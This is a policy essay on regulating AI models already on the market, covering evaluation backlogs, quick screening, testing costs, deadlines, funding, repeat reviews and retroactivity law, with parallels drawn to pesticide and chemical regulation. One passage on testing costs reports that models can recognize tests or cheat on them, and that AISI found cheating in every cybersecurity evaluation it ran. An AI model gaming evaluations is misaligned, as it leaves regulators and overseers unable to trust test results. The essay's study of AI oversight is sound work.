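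A low score on a test that uses little compute may also mean that the tester stopped too early. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models different limits on the number of tokens they could use for each task. About 8 percent of the tasks in one set of cybersecurity tests were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that one recent model could complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours.

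This is less of a problem for older models. AISI found that they gain less from a larger budget than newer models do, so a low-budget test should come closer to showing the most they can do. Quick screening may therefore work better for the backlog than for new releases, unless someone has retrained the older models in the meantime.

### How long the backlog would last

Suppose, as an illustration, that 60 existing models need an evaluation, that developers release 40 new ones a year, and that a regulator can complete 50 evaluations a year. The new models take up 40 of the 50, so the backlog shrinks by 10 a year and disappears after six years. In general, the time is

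N / (c − a)

where N is the number of existing models, a is the number of new ones each year, and c is the number of evaluations the regulator can complete each year. If c is not greater than a, the backlog never clears.

Six years is too long for AI. Hosted models usually last one to two and a half years, so providers would have retired nearly all the hosted models in the original 60 before the regulator finished.

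Now suppose the regulator first gives every model a quick check, which takes a tenth as much work as a full evaluation, and a quarter of the models then need the full one. Each model takes 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 of a full evaluation on average. The backlog then equals 21 full evaluations instead of 60, and new models require 14 a year instead of 40. The backlog clears in 21 / (50 − 14) years, or about seven months.

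| Share of models needing a full evaluation | Backlog, in full evaluations | New work each year | Years to clear at 50 a year | Years to clear at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no quick check | 60 | 40 | 6.0 | Never |
| 90% | 60 | 40 | 6.0 | Never |
| 75% | 51 | 34 | 3.2 | Never |
| 50% | 36 | 24 | 1.4 | Never |
| 25% | 21 | 14 | 0.6 | 21 |
| 10% | 12 | 8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The last column is closer to what one government institute does now. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 advanced systems over two years, or about 15 a year. AISI also does other research, so it could perhaps evaluate more models if that were its only job. Even so, a regulator of that size could clear the backlog within a few years only if most models needed no further evaluation after the quick check. If the check flagged 90 percent of them, it would save no work.

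Setting most models aside means missing some dangerous ones, as Canada may have done with chemicals. The regulator could look for them by fully evaluating a random sample of the models it set aside, but a small sample could easily miss them. In the example where a quarter of the models need a full evaluation, the regulator sets aside 45 of the 60. If five of those 45 were dangerous, a random sample of five would have about a 46 percent chance of including at least one.

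### Evidence from the provider

The regulator should be able to get data on a model without first showing that the model may be dangerous, which EPA had to do for chemicals under the 1976 law. REACH and the review of old drugs both put the burden on companies instead, and an AI law could do the same by letting a provider keep offering a model only if it files test results.

Regulators tend to lose influence once a product goes on sale. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA is most powerful before it approves a drug, when the company cannot earn anything from the drug without the agency's consent, and that the agency's ability to act drops significantly afterward. A law on existing models has to recreate some of the pressure that companies face before approval.

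The hosts of an open-weight model could share one file and split its cost, as companies did under REACH. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for overlapping tests, because each publishes only a final score. To let testers reuse more of each other's work, the required file should contain the instructions given to the model, the settings, the token limit and a record of every attempt. AISI also recommends showing how the score changes with the budget, since a score that is still rising when the test ends is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

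The German reviews of REACH files are a warning against relying entirely on companies' own tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by testers they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund independent evaluators.

Independent evaluators also need a right of access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies open their unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Some testers now get days instead of weeks, and many share a single connection with strict usage limits. Models already in use avoid part of this problem, because there is no launch to delay and anyone can pay to use a hosted model. But to find out what the underlying model can do, a tester still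 needs the provider to turn off its safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), developers frequently do this for US government testers. A law could require them to do it.

### Deadlines for both sides

EPA could suspend a pesticide if its maker did not deliver data on time, but pesticides stayed on sale when EPA itself was late. An AI law should set deadlines for both the provider and the regulator, and these deadlines would have to be much shorter than those for pesticides or chemicals. Providers might have three months to register a model and, if the quick check flagged it, another three to file data. The regulator might then have three months to decide.

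The rules could require a provider that missed its deadline to stop accepting new customers at once and shut the model down 60 days later, which would give existing customers time to move. If the regulator was late, automatic approval and automatic withdrawal both seem wrong. The rules could instead require the provider to publish its file and tell customers that nobody had reviewed it, which would at least make the regulator's delay visible.

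The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants Congress to set fixed deadlines for government review, although its proposal mainly concerns new models. It suggests deciding in advance whether a company that appeals may offer its model with temporary safeguards in the meantime. EPA's experience with asbestos and methylene chloride suggests this is worth settling early, because companies will probably sue over any important restriction.

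### Changes that require a new review

Under both the Clean Air Act and the EU's AI Act, a major change can end an exemption, which gives owners a reason to leave old products alone. This incentive would be weaker if every existing model already had to meet basic duties, because a change would then lead only to another test. A provider might still delay a safety fix to avoid the cost of a review, so the law should let providers make the fix first and test afterward.

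A model obviously needs a review after new training, but it may also need a review when its provider gives it new tools, weakens its safeguards or opens it to more people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already covers some of these changes. It calls for a new assessment when the company substantially changes how it offers an existing model, for example by releasing the weights, and the old assessment no longer fits. Unlike chemical law, an AI law should also require a review when outsiders find a much better way of using a model, even if the provider has changed nothing.

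Many hosted models change too often for a full review of every update. A provider could instead run a short automatic test after each update and compare the result with that of the last fully evaluated version, to catch small changes that add up. Researchers have shortened one common test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. But 100 questions may not be enough to detect a rare dangerous ability. If a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it.

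### What evaluations cost

Running standard tests on an AI model usually costs less than the €85,000 that the European Commission expected for a basic set of tests on a chemical. These are recent prices for AI agents, mostly from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*:

| Test | What the agent does | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions that require research and tools | $8 to $2,829 |
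| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | Often several hundred dollars |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 AI research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine tests, with nine different models | About $40,000 for all nine models |

The bug-fixing figure is from *EarlyEval* (2026), which also found that a related test with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

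The leaderboard's nine tests cost about $4,400 per model, but a single run can be misleading. In one well-known test of customer-service agents, an agent's success rate could fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running each test eight times would raise the cost to about $36,000 per model, or $2.1 million for the 60 models in the backlog example, which is a small amount for a national regulator.

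Tests of the most dangerous abilities can cost far more. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for text sent to Claude Opus 4.1, one attempt with 100 million tokens would cost $1,500. Eight attempts at each of ten such tasks would cost $120,000, although the actual cost would depend on how much text the model wrote and on discounts for repeated text.

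Good test material is expensive too. A company asked the testing firm EquiStamp to build a harder cybersecurity test around serious, undisclosed software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. A regulator could use the flaws to test many models, but only until they leaked or the software's makers fixed them.

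Better methods can reduce some of these costs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that ends a test once further attempts would barely change the result. The software requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, so that a rare success is less likely to go unnoticed. On public benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and writing, it saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned attempts. The savings could well be smaller in long cybersecurity exercises, where testers may be able to run only a few attempts to begin with.

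The tests also take longer as models improve. The Information reported that researchers told a machine learning conference in July that models can now work on one task for hours or days, so evaluating them can take as long. A tester can run many tasks at once but still has to wait for the longest one and then read the results. These results are less certain when models recognize a test or cheat on it, and AISI has found cheating in every cybersecurity evaluation it has run.

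### Money and staff

Governments already test some released models. By May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, its parent agency. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover assessments both before and after release. In July it worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it weaker at cybersecurity than the leading closed American models. But both bodies choose which models to test, and no law requires them to test the rest.

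DSIT, the British science ministry, gave AISI £66 million for one year and plans to provide £60 million annually through 2029/30. The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If the US center spent its entire budget on the 60 existing models in the example, it would have about $167,000 for each and nothing left for new ones. That would pay for a good set of standard tests, but not for many long or specialized ones.

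The US center also has problems that money alone would not solve. It hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In November it still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that political pressure could change or bury its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more influence and money. The White House budget office held up EPA's asbestos rules in the 1980s, which supports the critics' fear. In September 2026 the White House had still not released a voluntary testing framework it had finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

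Fees could provide steadier funding, as they did for pesticide reviews. A few large companies offer most of the widely used models, so fees based on revenue could raise a lot of money without burdening small developers. But a regulator that depends on companies for money may become reluctant to upset them. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA must regularly submit its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which could give them influence over the agency. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the fee formula in law for several years. It would also have to keep up its own funding, which it has not always done for pesticides.

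Private evaluators could add capacity. The Cato Institute proposes several specialized ones, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for hacking risks. The evaluators could test models before release and monitor them afterward. This seems more realistic than having one small office hire experts in every field. The supervising agencies would have to watch for companies choosing the most lenient evaluator, a danger the Cato Institute acknowledges.

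### Repeat evaluations

EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, which is far too slow for AI. Some developers have promised to repeat their own tests much more often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for another full assessment of a new or existing model once six months of improvements in training and testing methods had accumulated. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

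These commitments are useful but limited. They were designed mainly to detect whether a company's most capable models had reached a dangerous level, so older models with other faults may get little attention. A company can also rewrite its policy, and even California does not require it to promise retests.

Outside reviews of a whole company may be a better template for repeated evaluation. METR ran two rounds of risk assessment exercises in 2026, in February and March and again from August to October. It also still evaluates individual models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A regulator could similarly review each large company twice a year, covering all the models the company still offers and any incidents since the last review.

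Fully evaluating all 60 models in the example every year would exceed the regulator's capacity of 50 full evaluations, even if developers released nothing new. Two quick checks of each model a year would take only as much capacity as 12 full evaluations. The later checks should use larger token budgets because, as AISI notes, more people can afford a large budget as token prices fall. A model that is harmless at $10 per task may become harmful once $10 pays for ten times as many attempts.

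### What can be done about a dangerous model

If a hosted model fails its evaluation, the provider can block certain requests, remove a tool, limit access to approved customers or withdraw the model. The regulator can choose a remedy that fits the problem and check within days whether it worked.

The remaining options for an open-weight model are to intervene with the companies that host or use copies, warn people, and strengthen defenses. The carbon filters near DuPont's plant are a partial precedent because they protected residents from PFOA that nobody could recover.

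Hosts are the most practical place to start. A website that offers downloads can remove a dangerous model or add a warning, and a cloud company that runs the model for customers can filter requests or stop serving it. These measures would work better for large models than for small ones. At one byte per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so most people have to rent computers to use it. A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, needs about 16 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop, where no host can see what it does.

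The law could also require companies to test the products they build on open-weight models. A bank that uses such a model to score loan applicants can check whether it treats similar applicants differently, even if the bank didn't train the model. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style rules suit AI best at the product level, because testing a product for a particular purpose is easier than predicting everything a general model might do. Product testing would do little to stop a criminal from using a downloaded model to write malicious software.

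Defenses matter most for that kind of misuse, and tests of hosted models can show where to prepare them. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cybersecurity as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So if a new hosted model becomes able to exploit a common type of software flaw, software makers may have about half a year to fix such flaws before anyone can download a similar model. Many organizations take longer than that to update their systems, so publishing test results early would help, as long as the results did not give attackers instructions.

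### Whether lawmakers can impose duties on old models

Providers might object that it is unfair, or even illegal, to apply a new law to a model they released under the old rules. In the United States, the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment applies to criminal law. Courts allow much retroactive civil legislation, but they expect Congress to state clearly when it intends a law to be retroactive. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court described a retroactive law as one that attaches new legal consequences to events already completed.

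A duty to test a model within six months or stop offering it mostly avoids this problem, because it regulates what the provider does from now on. A fine for failing to test the model in 2024, when no law required testing, would be much harder to defend. EU law makes a similar distinction. New rules can normally apply to the future effects of an existing situation, but lawmakers need strong reasons to change the consequences of past events, and they must respect legitimate expectations.

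Even a retroactive law can be valid if the burden is reasonable. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the law passed. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) it blocked Congress from making a company pay for retired miners' health care more than 30 years after the company had left the coal business. By analogy, it would be legally risky to make a developer pay for every later use of weights it released years ago and no longer offers. Duties on the companies that host those weights today would be safer.

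A pesticide case is probably the closest precedent for demanding test data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto argued that EPA took its property by using or disclosing data the company had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court ruled that there was no taking where Monsanto knew the conditions and submitted the data anyway to sell pesticides. But the company had a possible claim for data it submitted in the 1970s, while the law explicitly promised confidentiality. An AI law should therefore specify from the start which results the regulator may publish or share.

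If the government relied on private evaluators, it would also have to make the final decisions itself. The D.C. Circuit found that FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers, probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the government had reviewed the decision. The Cato Institute concludes from this case and others that private organizations can write standards and run tests, but a public agency should have to approve any order that removes a model from the market.

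Restricting open weights could also raise free speech questions, since hosts may argue that publishing a model's parameters is a form of expression. Warnings and better defenses largely avoid that dispute.

### The burden on small and open developers

A testing requirement that is trivial for Google could make a university or a small company stop releasing models. Some makers of old pesticides gave up safe products because the tests cost more than the products earned, and developers could likewise give up useful open-weight models that earn nothing. Losing those models would hurt the researchers and small businesses that depend on them.

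The quick sort would remove much of the burden. A model with few users and weak abilities would need only a short registration, or none. For a somewhat more popular model, the standard tests would cost from $4,400 for one run to $36,000 for eight. A small company could probably afford the lower figure, but a university group with 20 models would need $88,000 to test each one once. The group could test the original model and submit much less for close variants, or the companies that profit from hosting the models could pay.

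The regulator should pay to test models that nobody will sponsor, so that they don't wait years for testing as the unsponsored ("orphan") chemicals in the HPV Challenge did. Testing 30 such models at $36,000 each would cost about $1.1 million, which is probably less than a dispute over who should pay would cost.

### Whether old models would distract from new ones

The strongest new models can do things that no older model can, and they gain the most from large test budgets. A regulator that assigned its best staff to models about to be retired could miss a much more serious danger in a new one. This is a good reason to test new models first, but not necessarily to ignore the old ones.

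In the backlog example, the regulator could fully evaluate all 40 new models each year and still have capacity for the equivalent of 10 more full evaluations. With a quick sort, the existing models would need the equivalent of 21 full evaluations, so the regulator could finish them in about two years without delaying any new models. It could also use the quiet periods between launches to evaluate existing models, since those results aren't needed before a release date.

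A regulator that could complete only 15 full evaluations a year would have to leave many new models without one, and any time it spent on old models would leave less for new ones. It should probably limit its work on old models to the register and quick checks, which for 60 models would take as much time as six full evaluations. It could make an exception for old models with very many users or a known serious fault, and require their providers to pay an accredited evaluator for the rest of the work.
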